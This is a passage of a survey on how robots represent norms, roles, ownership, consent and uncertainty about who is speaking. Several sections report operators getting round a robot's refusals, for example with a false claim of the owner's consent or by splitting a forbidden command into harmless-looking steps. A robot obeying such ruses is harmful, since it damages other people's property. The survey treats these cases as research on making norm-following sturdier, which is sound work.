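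A related project tested the approach on a larger scale. *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies* (Wasik, Tomic and Saffiotti, 2018) translates abstract norms into constraints on how people and robots cooperate. It evaluates the result in 30 experiments with real robots and an assessment with 40 participants.

### Learning to behave like a buyer

In a later paper, *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti trained simulated robots to comply with norms instead of planning each action. The researchers supplied the norms, and the robots learned by trial and error how to move and act to satisfy them. A program rewarded the robots when they complied.

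The 2019 version classes each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. It needs the neutral state because a buyer who is still walking towards the shelf has not yet paid but hasn't done anything wrong. This version also tightens the meaning of "before", so that a "before" norm is fulfilled only if both actions happen in the right order. If a buyer receives goods before paying, a norm that requires payment first is violated at once.

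The robot Robby had to pick up a battery in a shop with 13 items and then pay for it at the till. When Robby's program received detailed information about every item, only one of ten training runs succeeded. A second version received detailed information only about the objects named in the institution, such as "the goods" and "the place to pay". This cut the input from 162 numbers to 39, and almost all the runs succeeded.

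Because the program in the second version had learned to fetch "the goods", Robby fetched a drill as soon as the researchers changed the artifact grounding from battery to drill. They also moved the program to a robot named Forky in a simulated factory yard, where lifting a box counted as getting the goods and leaving it at a disposal hatch counted as paying. Forky managed the task in most attempts without further training, while a program trained from scratch in the yard made no significant progress in four million steps.

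Forky pays nobody. The program carried over a movement pattern of finding one thing, picking it up and taking it to another place. The example shows that the word "pay" means little until somebody grounds it. A robot can therefore learn to behave like a buyer without representing that it owes the seller anything.

### Judging the care-home resident's request

These models cover part of what a robot would need to answer the care-home resident who asks for help in their room. Unlike Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 rules, they can represent a post, and the post can exist without a request to create it. But the 2018 framework would need several additions.

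First, its role grounding is a function, so an agent can have at most one role. A robot that both supervised the common area and delivered medicine would need a special combined role. Ten basic roles would give 45 possible pairs to write out. The 2019 version makes the role grounding a relation, so one agent can have several roles.

Both versions still work with one institution at a time. Tomic and colleagues note that a customer in a shop must also avoid bumping into people, and in 2018 they gave the example of a game played in a school that has its own rules. A care-home robot would likewise be subject to the norms of its shift, its building and ordinary politeness all at once.

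Second, the obligations do not depend on requests. A norm such as must((Attendant, Help, Resident)) requires every attendant to help at least once, even if no one asks. However, the framework lets designers define new kinds of norm, so they could add one that is satisfied only if help follows every request.

Third, the norm refers to residents in general, not to the one who asked. Under the published definition of "must", an attendant that helped one resident would meet its obligation even if it ignored the other nineteen. Fasli's commitments and the relational pairs of Williams and colleagues avoid this problem because they specify both parties.

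The trajectories in Tomic and colleagues' framework could be used to apply Traum and Allen's three-way test to requests, though Tomic and colleagues do not use the framework for this purpose. The robot is obliged to bring about the requested result φ if every possible trajectory that follows the norms includes φ, and forbidden to do so if none does. If only some include φ, the robot is permitted but not obliged.

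A planner could test whether φ is obligatory by searching for a compliant way to continue that leaves φ out. If it found none, and there was at least one compliant way that included φ, then φ would be obligatory for the robot.

The following norms are an invented illustration. From two until six, a robot is the attendant in the common area:

- **Post:** the attendant stays in the common area throughout its shift.
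- **Help:** if a resident asks the attendant for help, it helps that resident before the shift ends.

The post also needs a new kind of norm, because the published "at" norm limits only where an agent performs an action. An attendant that had stopped attending could leave the post without violating it.

At three o'clock, a resident asks the robot for help in their room. Going violates the first norm, and staying violates the second. No trajectory adheres to both, so the test can't determine what the robot should do. The program can report that the norms conflict, but not which one should take priority.

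The designer could avoid this conflict by limiting the second norm so that it covers only help given in the common area. The robot would then be forbidden to go to the room and could explain that it is on duty until six. At six, a new role grounding could make it a room visitor, with a duty to help residents in their rooms. If the same resident then made the same request, the robot would be obliged to help. To handle emergencies, the designer would still need to add an exception or rank the norms.

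### Judging an action by the role

Some researchers think a robot should consider what its role requires, not only whether a norm allows an action. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) draws on Confucian role ethics, in which a relationship such as father and daughter also determines how the father should behave. On this view, a good robot fulfils its roles well. Its response to a questionable request should depend on factors such as its role, its relationship with the speaker and how well it knows that person.

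Wen (2021), in *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, proposes turning this idea into a test. Before acting, a robot would have to determine whether the action is benevolent with respect to the robot's roles, especially its roles in relation to the people the action affects. According to Wen, DIARC at the time checked only whether someone had listed the action as unacceptable or its immediate results as forbidden.

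The test helps identify people the attendant could overlook if it only checked the speaker's authority. If the attendant leaves the common area, this affects the residents who remain there, so it has to consider its role towards them as well as towards the speaker.

One objection is that somebody still has to specify which actions are "benevolent" for an attendant, usually by writing norms or comparing outcomes. The theory would then depend on the kinds of ethics it was meant to improve on. Zhu and colleagues turned to Confucian ethics partly because rule-based theories do not handle changing contexts well, and a list of rules for each role could have the same problem.

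Williams and colleagues accept that the definition of benevolence has to come from somewhere, and they propose a hybrid. The robot first represents its roles and relationships. The designer then specifies what is benevolent for each role, either with deontic norms or with a utilitarian calculation, which compares the good and bad consequences of each option. They argue that roles would still be the foundation of the robot's decisions and would make role-based explanations easy to give.

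Whether an action is benevolent for a role can depend on whether the robot judges it by norms or by outcomes. Suppose the common area is empty when the resident asks for help. Under a norm that attendants stay at their post, going to the room is not benevolent for the role. If the robot compares outcomes, going is probably benevolent, because the resident benefits and nobody loses. The role is the same in both cases, so the role alone doesn't determine whether the action is benevolent.

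Short lists of general principles do not remove this difficulty. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed three for robots, the first being that a robot must "first and foremost fulfill its assigned role". Under this principle, the attendant would have to stay at its post if its role is to watch the common area, but might have to go to the room if its role is to look after the residents. Williams and colleagues doubt that such principles would work as rules inside a robot, because the principles are ambiguous and hard to compute. They suggest using them to assess a finished design, by asking whether the robot behaves as its role requires.

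In 2021, much of the hybrid was still a plan. Wen was developing the representations and intended to then write the algorithms for judging actions and connect them to DIARC. The relationship-based program that Wen, Han and Williams later built uses the norm-based option, so its norms, rather than a separate test of benevolence, determine which actions the robot must refuse.

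## Representing actions, property and implied permission

When a contractor asks a robot for one more floor plank, the robot might find one in the contractor's van and a similar board in the neighbour's fence. Its duty to supply a plank doesn't determine which it may take. To decide, it has to represent the actions needed to get each one, who owns the things it would use, and what those owners have agreed to.

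### Performing an action and bringing about a result

A duty can require a robot to perform a particular action or to bring about a result. A robot with a duty to knock before entering a bedroom does not fulfil it by ringing a bell, even though the bell might warn the resident just as well. A robot with a duty to make sure that the resident has water can pour a glass, bring a bottle or ask a nurse to help. The contractor's request creates a duty to bring about a result.

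Logicians have disputed whether obligations to act or obligations about states of affairs are basic. Von Wright's 1951 system applied the operator O to kinds of act, and a later one applied it to states of affairs, such as a window being open. Peter Geach objected that obligations belong to people, whom a logic of how the world ought to be leaves out. The operator E, "sees to it that", partly meets this objection because it includes an agent as well as a result. If φ is "the contractor has another plank", OE(r)φ means that robot r has a duty to see to it that the contractor has another plank, but it does not specify any action.

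E(r)φ implies φ, so a robot that searches an empty van and returns without the plank has not fulfilled its duty, however carefully it looked. If a colleague brings the plank first, φ is true but E(r)φ is not, because the colleague saw to it. The contractor would be unlikely to object, so a designer should let the duty lapse once φ is true.

### Two agents and one board

The theory of normative positions combines O and E to list every position that agents can have towards a result. The Swedish philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl developed the theory. The computer scientist Marek Sergot later extended it to any number of agents and results and automated much of the work.

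Let ψ be "the board is off the fence". The robot can see to it that ψ, see to it that ¬ψ, or do neither, and so can the contractor. That gives nine combinations, but two are impossible, because one agent cannot succeed in taking the board off while the other succeeds in keeping it on. Seven remain:

| | The robot | The contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the board off | Takes the board off |
| 2 | Takes the board off | Does neither |
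| 3 | Does neither | Takes the board off |
| 4 | Does neither | Does neither |
| 5 | Keeps the board on | Does neither |
| 6 | Does neither | Keeps the board on |
| 7 | Keeps the board on | Keeps the board on |

A consistent set of norms permits at least one of these seven rows, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 127 possible normative positions. The neighbour's property right forbids rows 1 to 3. If the contractor had also promised to protect the fence, only rows 6 and 7 would be permitted.

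The list helps a designer find gaps in the norms. Suppose the neighbour tells the contractor, "You can have that board." This permits row 3, but it isn't clear whether it permits rows 1 and 2, in which the robot takes part. The neighbour may not care who pulls the board off, or may not want a robot in the garden. The theory can't be used to settle which is true, but it shows the designer that somebody has to settle it. Doing this analysis by hand soon becomes impractical, since adding the neighbour as a third agent gives 15 rows and 32,767 positions.

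### Checking each step of a plan

When someone asks a robot for a result without saying how to achieve it, the robot has to find a plan and check whether it is allowed to take each step. The following plans are invented examples and assume that the neighbour hasn't agreed to anything.

| Step | What must be true first | Effect | Owner | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fence:** enter the garden | The gate is open | The robot is at the fence | Neighbour | No |
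| Pull off a board | The robot is at the fence | The robot holds the board, and the fence has a gap | Neighbour | No |
| Hand over the board | The robot holds the board | The contractor has a plank | Neighbour | No |
| **Van:** open the van | The robot has the key | The van is open | Contractor | Yes |
| Lift out a plank | The van is open | The robot holds the plank | Contractor | Yes |
| Hand over the plank | The robot holds the plank | The contractor has a plank | Contractor | Yes |

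Both plans give the contractor a plank, so a robot that checked only the requested result could not tell them apart. A plan is permissible only if the robot may take each step in the situation it would be in at that point. The fence plan fails this test, so the robot should look for another. If the van were empty, the robot might buy a plank, but it would need permission to spend the contractor's money. If it found no permissible plan, it should tell the contractor.

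The robot cannot fill in the last two columns just by looking at the planks. It has to learn who owns what, and the contractor never explicitly said it could open the van.

### A robot that learned who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* describes a system that Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built to learn who owns what and the rules about that property. They demonstrated it on Baxter, a two-armed robot.

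The system stores three kinds of information:

- **Norms** forbid an action under certain conditions. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" forbids throwing away anything that somebody owns.
- **Permissions for particular objects** allow or forbid an action on one thing, such as Blake's favourite pencil.
- **Ownership probabilities** link each object to each possible owner. They can add up to more than one, because people can own things jointly.

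If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, and nobody else could own it, the norm against throwing away owned things applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the norm if this strength exceeds a threshold that the user sets. A user might want a lower threshold for throwing a wallet away than for picking it up, because throwing it away is harder to undo.

The system treats any action that no rule forbids as allowed, including actions that its rules simply don't cover.

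People teach the system by correcting it. If someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" when the robot goes to pick up a mug, the robot learns that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system can also generalise from examples. When someone forbids an action on an object, the system looks for a rule that covers this case and as few allowed cases as possible. It narrows a rule when someone allows an action that the rule forbids.

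A robot can also infer from a prohibition that an object is owned. Suppose the robot gives Alexis and Blake each an independent 30% chance of owning a mug, so there is a 51% chance that at least one of them does. Its only rule about throwing things away forbids throwing away owned objects. If someone tells it not to throw the mug away, it can infer that at least one of them owns it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that each person is an owner rises to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59%.

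Tan and colleagues tested the learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five. The system had to learn three rules from examples: never throw away owned blocks, never pick up the second person's blocks, and never collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed.

| | Examples for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
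|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A system that allowed everything would have scored 58.3%, so the results for a quarter of the blocks are less impressive than they look. In a separate test, after learning who owned half the blocks, the system predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. This test used a simulation where each person's belongings lay close together and their owner handled them often, which made ownership easier to predict.

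Tan and colleagues also had the system clear all 20 blocks while a simulated instructor corrected its mistakes. It made about six mistakes when throwing blocks away and about six when collecting them, compared with 15 and 8.75 for a system that allowed everything. Because the robot had to pick up a block before throwing it away or collecting it, it also had to learn which blocks it was allowed to pick up.

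In the demonstration, a Baxter robot starts to throw away a red object, and a user stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot finishes clearing the workspace but leaves the other red objects alone, because it correctly predicts that they belong to the same person. A second user then tells it to throw away one of the first user's objects, and the robot refuses and apologises. When the second user claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the command, the robot obeys.

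The refusal shows that the robot can apply a norm that protects one person's property against a command from another. But the second user only had to claim ownership to get around the refusal. Tan and colleagues also note that the system learns norms only for the robot's own actions, cannot represent borrowing, and has no method for resolving conflicts between norms.

### Owners, borrowers and shared things

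Later systems are better at identifying owners. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* describes a robot that first asks a language model whether an object, such as a red mug, is more likely to be shared or belong to one person. It then asks people only about the objects that probably have an individual owner.

The person using an object may not own it. For example, a child may be using a parent's computer. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Whose Is This?* with a system that gives a language model each person's role and occupation and a record of who has used the object. A statistical method then produces a set of plausible owners, and the robot asks a question only if that set leaves too much doubt. In a simulated home, the system identified exactly the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time.

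*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a system that a Spot robot used to infer who owned objects from what it saw in an office. The system treats drinking from a bottle as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and it can answer "shared" or "unknown". The robot succeeded in nine or ten out of ten runs on each of four kinds of navigation task that depended on ownership, such as going to one person's backpack when a similar one was nearby. On three hours of sitcom footage, where people often passed things around, the system answered about 84% of the ownership questions correctly.

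Both of these systems use ownership to find objects, so that a robot can respond to "bring me my cup". Neither determines whether the robot may take an object from the person who owns it. They could fill in the "Owner" column of the plank table, but not the "Permitted?" column.

### What consent changes

Consent can make a forbidden action permissible. With the owner's consent, what would have been theft becomes a gift. For the fence, this could be written as a rule, where n is the neighbour, x is the board and r is the robot:

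- owns(n, x) ∧ ¬consents(n, r, take(x)) ⇒ O(r→n)¬E(r)taken(x)

The robot owes the neighbour a duty not to take the board unless the neighbour consents. If the neighbour later withdraws consent, the duty returns. The difficult part of this illustrative rule is consents(n, r, take(x)), because the robot can't observe consent directly.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, draw on the law of intentional wrongs, such as trespass and battery, to explain what a robot would have to recognise. In that law, consent is a person's willingness, and words and gestures are only evidence of it. They distinguish several kinds, including these four:

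| Kind of consent | What is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A diner tells a waiter to take a plate |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but the other party reasonably believes they are | A nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to the nurse, dislikes being touched |
| Presumed | The person has not consented, but would if asked | A bystander pushes a child out of the path of a car |
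| Constructive | The act is justified even if the person objects | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |

A request usually implies the speaker's own consent. Someone who tells a waiter to take a plate can't sensibly object that the waiter had no permission to take it. Likewise, the contractor's request lets the robot open the van and lift out a plank, assuming the contractor owns both. But the contractor can't give permission to use other people's things.

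Briggs and colleagues read implicit consent into the contractor's request. If the contractor asks for a plank from the fence next door, that consent is at best *apparent*, unless the neighbour really has agreed. According to Sarathy and colleagues, apparent consent excuses the actor, but the act is still wrong. Presumed consent wouldn't help either, because it generally requires an emergency or a minor act that is customary in the community. The robot should ask the neighbour first, because asking takes less time than repairing the fence.

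The robot must also represent the limits of consent. A person can refuse, postpone a decision, set a condition or change their mind. A diner who says "not yet" when a waiter offers wine hasn't agreed, but hasn't refused wine for the whole evening either. The person must also be capable of consenting, act voluntarily and have the information they need, which is important for robots that work with children or people with dementia.

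In *LUDIUS*, a benchmark for household robots, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply a strict rule about the scope of permission. In one example, the robot asks whether to clear away a cup, and the resident answers that the table will have a bit more room now. The robot should clear away only that cup. Likewise, a request for one plank from a van doesn't permit the robot to empty the van.

Consent to handle someone's property can be implied, so asking the owner is not always necessary. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a hospital cleaner throws away a patient's empty food containers and greeting cards. The patient owns both, but expects a cleaner to remove the containers, so the cleaner's role implies consent. The cards are there to cheer the patient up, and even asking to throw them away might be inappropriate. A robot cleaner would need to know what each object is for as well as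 who owns it.

A robot may also hear a false report of consent. Briggs imagines a robot that must not knock down towers of cans that don't belong to its operator. It refuses to knock down the red tower until the operator claims that the owner has given it away. The robot believes this and destroys the tower. If it believed nothing the operator said after an improper command, it could not accept a correction from someone who had confused two towers. A robot could check an important claim with the owner before doing anything irreversible.

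Sarathy and colleagues describe what a robot would need but did not build one. They suggest starting with rules that link cues, such as a diner pushing a plate away, to permissions. But the same cue can mean different things, so the robot would also have to consider the setting.

### When a command has several meanings

"Get me a plank" is ambiguous if a robot can see one plank in the van and another in the fence. Asking which one the speaker means suggests that the robot would be willing to take either.

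Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, found that the DIARC architecture asked for clarification before it checked whether an action was permissible. If someone told a robot to punch "the student", it could ask whether they meant Alice or Bob. Even if the robot then refused to punch Alice, it would leave the impression that it might punch Bob.

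In their revised method, the robot first makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates each meaning of the command there. It drops any meaning that it could not carry out or that would require a forbidden action or state. Its response depends on how many are left:

- If there are none, it refuses and explains what is wrong with each meaning.
- If there is one, it states that it assumes the speaker means this one, and starts to act.
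- If there are several, it asks the speaker to choose among them.

Jackson and Williams demonstrated the method with a simulated robot, two notebooks and two vases. The robot may fetch either notebook, so when told "Get the notebook", it asks which one. It refuses the command "Destroy the notebook" because it must not destroy anything. One vase is too fragile for it to move, so when asked to get "the vase", it says it will fetch the plastic one. In the plank case, a robot with suitable property norms would rule out the fence and go to the van.

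Jackson and Williams then tested one part of the method in an online experiment. Each participant watched one of two versions of a video in which a man alone in an office with a Pepper robot asks it to steal "the cash box". There are two cash boxes. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either, because stealing is forbidden. The researchers analysed answers from 80 people.

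Those who saw the robot refuse rated it as more intelligent and its response as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible, and they rated complying as less permissible for the robot. This last difference had the weakest evidence of the four, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, meaning the data were 18.7 times as likely if the predicted difference existed as if it didn't. The factor was about 12,900 for the robot's apparent view of the theft.

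The experiment gives good evidence that asking "which one?" about a theft suggests that stealing is acceptable. It does not show whether the refusal strengthened people's opposition to stealing or only avoided weakening it, because no group rated the theft without hearing one of the two replies. It also didn't test cases where only one permissible meaning is left. In those cases, the robot may misunderstand the speaker, for example if the contractor meant a third plank that the robot could not see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot will at least do something permissible, but they suggest asking for confirmation where a mistake would be serious.

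The method also becomes impractical when a command has too many possible meanings to simulate or list in a question. "Take the thing to the place" might have thousands. A simulation can rule out a harmful meaning only if it predicts the harm.

### Which consequences belong to the action

When the robot pulls a board off the fence, it leaves a gap. The neighbour's dog might then escape and cause an accident. The robot has to decide which of these consequences to consider when it works out whether it may take the board.

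The logic of E does not settle this, because "the robot sees to it that the board is off" does not imply "the robot sees to it that there is a gap", even if taking the board guarantees a gap. Kanger, Lindahl and Sergot had good reason to leave out a rule that whoever sees to a result also sees to everything it guarantees. Every result guarantees that 2 + 2 = 4, so the rule would imply that the robot saw to that as well. The designer therefore has to list the gap as a separate effect, as in the plank table, and the robot has to check whether it is permitted to cause the gap.

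One reasonable policy is to count every effect that the robot can predict and that some norm covers. Pulling off the board also makes noise, which may not matter at noon but would matter at midnight if a norm protected people's sleep. This policy lets the robot ignore most effects, such as tiny movements of dust, but the robot still needs to know all the ways its actions could damage a fence or wake somebody.

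This is a form of the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for the difficulty of describing an action in logic without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term more broadly, for the difficulty of working out which consequences matter without considering them all. In his story, the first robot fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action. The second fails because it spends its time deriving irrelevant implications, and the third because it spends its time listing the implications it should ignore.

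Briggs shows that the problem affects even the robot with the towers of cans. It refuses the command "knock down the red tower", but if the operator tells it to turn to face the tower and then go straight, it drives into the tower, because no rule connects going straight with knocking anything down. A programmer could add that rule, but the operator could then get around it by using a tower hidden behind another, or by making a neighbouring tower fall on the red one. Each new ability, such as throwing or moving objects, creates more possibilities, and a robot that tried to check them all might never act.

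Briggs suggests the robot could say what it expects to happen, for example that going straight would knock down the red tower. An operator who had overlooked this could then withdraw the command. If the robot gave this warning and the operator insisted, the robot would have evidence that the operator intended the harm. This can work only for consequences the robot has predicted.

Robots can now use large vision-language models, which provide general knowledge about consequences without anyone having to write it down as rules. Kim and colleagues tested such models in simulated homes. In the 100 episodes about safety, six of the seven frontier models passed 70% to 86%, while the much older GPT-4o passed 22%. Some failures involved consequences that most adults would foresee, such as the danger of an electrical appliance in water or broken glass left on a counter.

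Inaction has consequences too. In one safety episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. If the robot only refuses, the cup stays within her reach, so the robot must also move the cup away to pass the episode.

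## Reasoning when roles and context are uncertain

A real robot has to infer facts such as "Dana belongs to the maintenance team" from clues such as a uniform, and it can get them wrong. The loan example left out this uncertainty by treating such facts as simply true or false. A robot may also be unsure whether a norm's conditions hold, for example whether a patient on the floor has collapsed or is doing exercises. Williams and colleagues, who wrote the role-based norms for police officers and teachers, add that contexts and roles keep changing, so a robot can't assume its information is up to date.

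### Two numbers instead of one

A robot could give each fact a probability, but a probability of 0.5 can mean two things. The robot may have plenty of evidence that half the people in this uniform are nurses, or it may have no evidence at all. *Dempster-Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence, separates these cases by giving each claim an interval [α, β]:

- The lower bound α, called *belief*, is the share of the evidence that supports the claim.
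- The upper bound β, called *plausibility*, is 1 minus the share that supports the opposite. It shows how far the claim remains possible.
- The width, β − α, is the share that supports neither side, and it measures the robot's ignorance.

If 0.8 of the evidence suggests that a speaker is a nurse, 0.05 suggests that the speaker is not, and 0.15 fits either, the interval is [0.8, 0.95]. Evidence split evenly for and against gives [0.5, 0.5], and no evidence gives [0, 1].

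In *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, Williams, Briggs and colleagues use these intervals to interpret what people say to robots. They give two reasons for not using ordinary probabilities. Nobody can observe how likely a speaker is to have each intention, and the robot would need a starting probability for every combination of intention and context.

They combine intervals with two rules:

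- **Conjunction:** claims with intervals [α<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>1</sub>] and [α<sub>2</sub>, β<sub>2</sub>] are jointly true with the interval [α<sub>1</sub>α<sub>2</sub>, β<sub>1</sub>β<sub>2</sub>].
- **Inference:** if a norm's conditions have the interval [α, β] and the norm itself has [α<sub>N</sub>, β<sub>N</sub>], the conclusion has [α·α<sub>N</sub>, β<sub>N</sub>].

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a kitchen robot looking for something to cut a tomato with. The robot has a belief of 0.95 that a knife has a sharp edge, and it is certain that it is in a kitchen. The rule that sharp objects in kitchens are good for cutting has the interval [0.8, 1]. Since 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.76, the conclusion that the robot can cut with the knife has the interval [0.76, 1].

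The upper bound stays at 1 no matter how unsure the robot is that the knife's edge is sharp, because the rule covers only what follows if its conditions hold. If they fail, the robot can't infer from the rule whether the knife can cut.

### A norm with an interval on every part

Williams and colleagues attach such an interval to each part of their role-based norms:

- N<sub>[αN, βN]</sub> := R<sub>[αR, βR]</sub> ∧ C<sub>[αC, βC]</sub> ⇒ A<sub>[αA, βA]</sub>

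In the police example, the interval on R shows how sure the robot is that X is a police officer and Y is a driver. The interval on C shows how sure it is that X is on duty and Y is speeding. The interval on N shows how sure it is of the norm itself, and the interval on A shows how sure it is of the conclusion.

In English, the norm is that the officer "can issue tickets" to the driver, but the conclusion in the formula is just issue_tickets(X, Y), which would look the same if officers *must* issue tickets. A robot officer that treated the conclusion as a duty would ticket every speeding driver instead of letting some off with a warning. The interval [0.9, 1] doesn't distinguish the two, since it could belong to a near-certain permission or a near-certain duty.

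Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, explain why the difference between prescriptions and permissions matters when a robot plans. A prescription (a norm that requires something) gives the robot a new goal. A permission only confirms a goal it already has, and a prohibition makes it stop pursuing one. If a care-home robot reads permission to enter residents' rooms for cleaning as a prescription, it acquires the goal of entering every room, including those where people are asleep. If it instead reads a prescription to clean the rooms as a permission, it leaves them dirty until something else gives it the goal of cleaning them.

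Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had already published a format that avoids this problem, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. It puts the interval on an explicit operator for obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In their library example, O<sub>Lib</sub><sup>[0.9, 1]</sup> quiet means that the robot is nearly certain it must be quiet in the library. A robot could use this operator in the conclusion of a role-based norm.

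### A probable nurse in a probable emergency

The following example is an invented illustration. A person, b, asks a ward robot, r, to fetch the emergency trolley. The norm is that a ward robot must do what a nurse asks in an emergency:

- {Nurse(b), WardRobot(r)} ∧ {emergency ∧ asks(b, r, φ)} ⇒ OE(r)φ

The robot is certain of its own role and of what it heard. It assigns Nurse(b) the interval [0.8, 0.95] based on the person's clothes, and an emergency the interval [0.7, 0.9] based on the noise in the corridor. The norm has the interval [0.9, 1].

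1. The conditions jointly have the interval [0.8 × 0.7, 0.95 × 0.9], or about [0.56, 0.86].
2. The obligation has the interval [0.56 × 0.9, 1], or about [0.50, 1].

The robot now needs a way to decide whether this is enough. The dialogue system of Williams, Briggs and colleagues scores an interval as follows:

- λ = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p), where p = β / (1 + β − α)

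The score is 1 if the robot is certain that a claim is true or certain that it is false, and 0 if the interval is centred on 0.5. The robot asks for clarification if the score is below 0.1. The score is used to check whether the robot has understood the speaker, but it can also be applied to an obligation. Here the score, λ, is about 0.08, so the robot asks, "Are you a nurse on this ward?" If the person's badge raises the interval for Nurse(b) to [0.98, 1], the obligation rises to [0.62, 1] and λ to 0.15, so the robot fetches the trolley.

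This norm can never give the robot a reason to decline. If the speaker is probably a visitor, with [0.05, 0.2] for Nurse(b), the interval for the obligation is [0.03, 1], and the robot keeps asking. Even if the robot were certain that the speaker was a visitor, the upper bound would stay at 1. The robot also needs a second norm, under which a request from someone who isn't a nurse creates no duty. The robot's belief that the visitor is not a nurse is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so if this second norm has the interval [0.95, 1], 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 of the evidence supports having no duty.

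Williams, Briggs and colleagues merge the results of different rules with Yager's rule, which counts conflicting evidence as ignorance. With both norms in place, the robot gets these results:

| Speaker | Interval for Nurse(b) | Interval for the obligation | λ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a nurse | [0.8, 0.95] | [0.48, 0.98] | 0.07 | Ask |
| Nurse with a checked badge | [0.98, 1] | [0.62, 1] | 0.15 | Act |
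| Probably a visitor | [0.05, 0.2] | [0.01, 0.26] | 0.26 | Decline, or help as a favour |

The calculation has three weaknesses. First, multiplying the bounds treats "b is a nurse" and "there is an emergency" as independent, although nurses tend to gather at emergencies. Without that assumption, the bounds on the probability that both are true widen from the [0.56, 0.86] in step 1 to [0.50, 0.90].

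Second, every extra condition lowers the result. Five conditions with a belief of 0.9 each have a joint belief of 0.59, so a carefully written norm may look weaker than a crude one. Malle, Bello and Scheutz think it implausible that people store a context as a long conjunction, and suggest a single estimate of how likely the context is, given all its features.

Third, λ is 0 for both [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1], so it does not distinguish evenly divided evidence from no evidence, a distinction the intervals were meant to preserve. A robot with no evidence has good reason to ask, but one more answer may not help much if the robot already has a great deal of evenly divided evidence.

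### Recognising the context

The example assumed that the robot had already found the relevant norm. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) explored two models of how a context activates norms, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe what each model would require of a robot.

In one model, the robot collects features until a particular context is likely, then activates all the norms for that context. For example, an alarm, running staff and an open trolley might together activate the norms for an emergency. In the other model, single features activate norms directly, so seeing someone else's phone activates the norm against picking it up. The robot never has to decide which context it is in, and relies on related features appearing together. A robot using the first model gets the whole set of norms wrong if it misclassifies the situation.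 With the second model, one misleading feature activates one wrong norm, but the robot could miss a norm that depends on the situation as a whole.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote in 2019 that artificial agents could not recognise relations such as "this person in this role performs this action in this space". Systems such as COOL can now infer who owns an object, but a nurse's authority over a particular robot is harder to recognise because it may have no visible signs.

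A robot in a nursing home has fewer contexts to tell apart and can look for a few reliable signs of each. Malle, Bello and Scheutz also suggest that before pursuing a goal, the robot could compare it with the short list of duties for its current context. If it found no match, it could say, "This goal is not among my duties…" This would let the robot identify many requests it isn't obliged to fulfill without searching every prohibition it knows.

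### Learning norms from people's judgements

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle estimate the intervals on the norms themselves from people's answers in two online experiments. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes these experiments in more detail.

In the first experiment, 100 people each looked at four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path. They had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. In the second, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene, half of them common answers for that scene and half common answers for other scenes.

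People accepted 97% of the permitted actions from the same scene but only 66% of those from other scenes. For the library, the second figure was 43%. A robot that learned one general list of permitted actions would therefore often be wrong. Prescriptions were even more specific to the scene, with 95% of the most common ones coming up for only one.

The learning algorithm starts each norm at [0, 1] and updates both bounds with every person's answer. For the lower bound, the update is:

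- Bel<sub>new</sub>(N) = p<sub>1</sub> · Bel<sub>old</sub>(N) + p<sub>2</sub> · Bel(N | d)

Here d is the new answer, and the weights p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> add up to 1. The upper bound has a matching update. As a simplified example, suppose each new answer has a weight of 0.1 and counts fully for or against the norm. A "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" then changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. Either answer narrows the interval by a tenth, so the width depends on how many people have answered, and what they answered affects the centre.

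Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle then simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom while receiving people's judgements. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted the judgements it received there towards both rooms. The table shows three of the permissions they learned:

| Permission | People who agreed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
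| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

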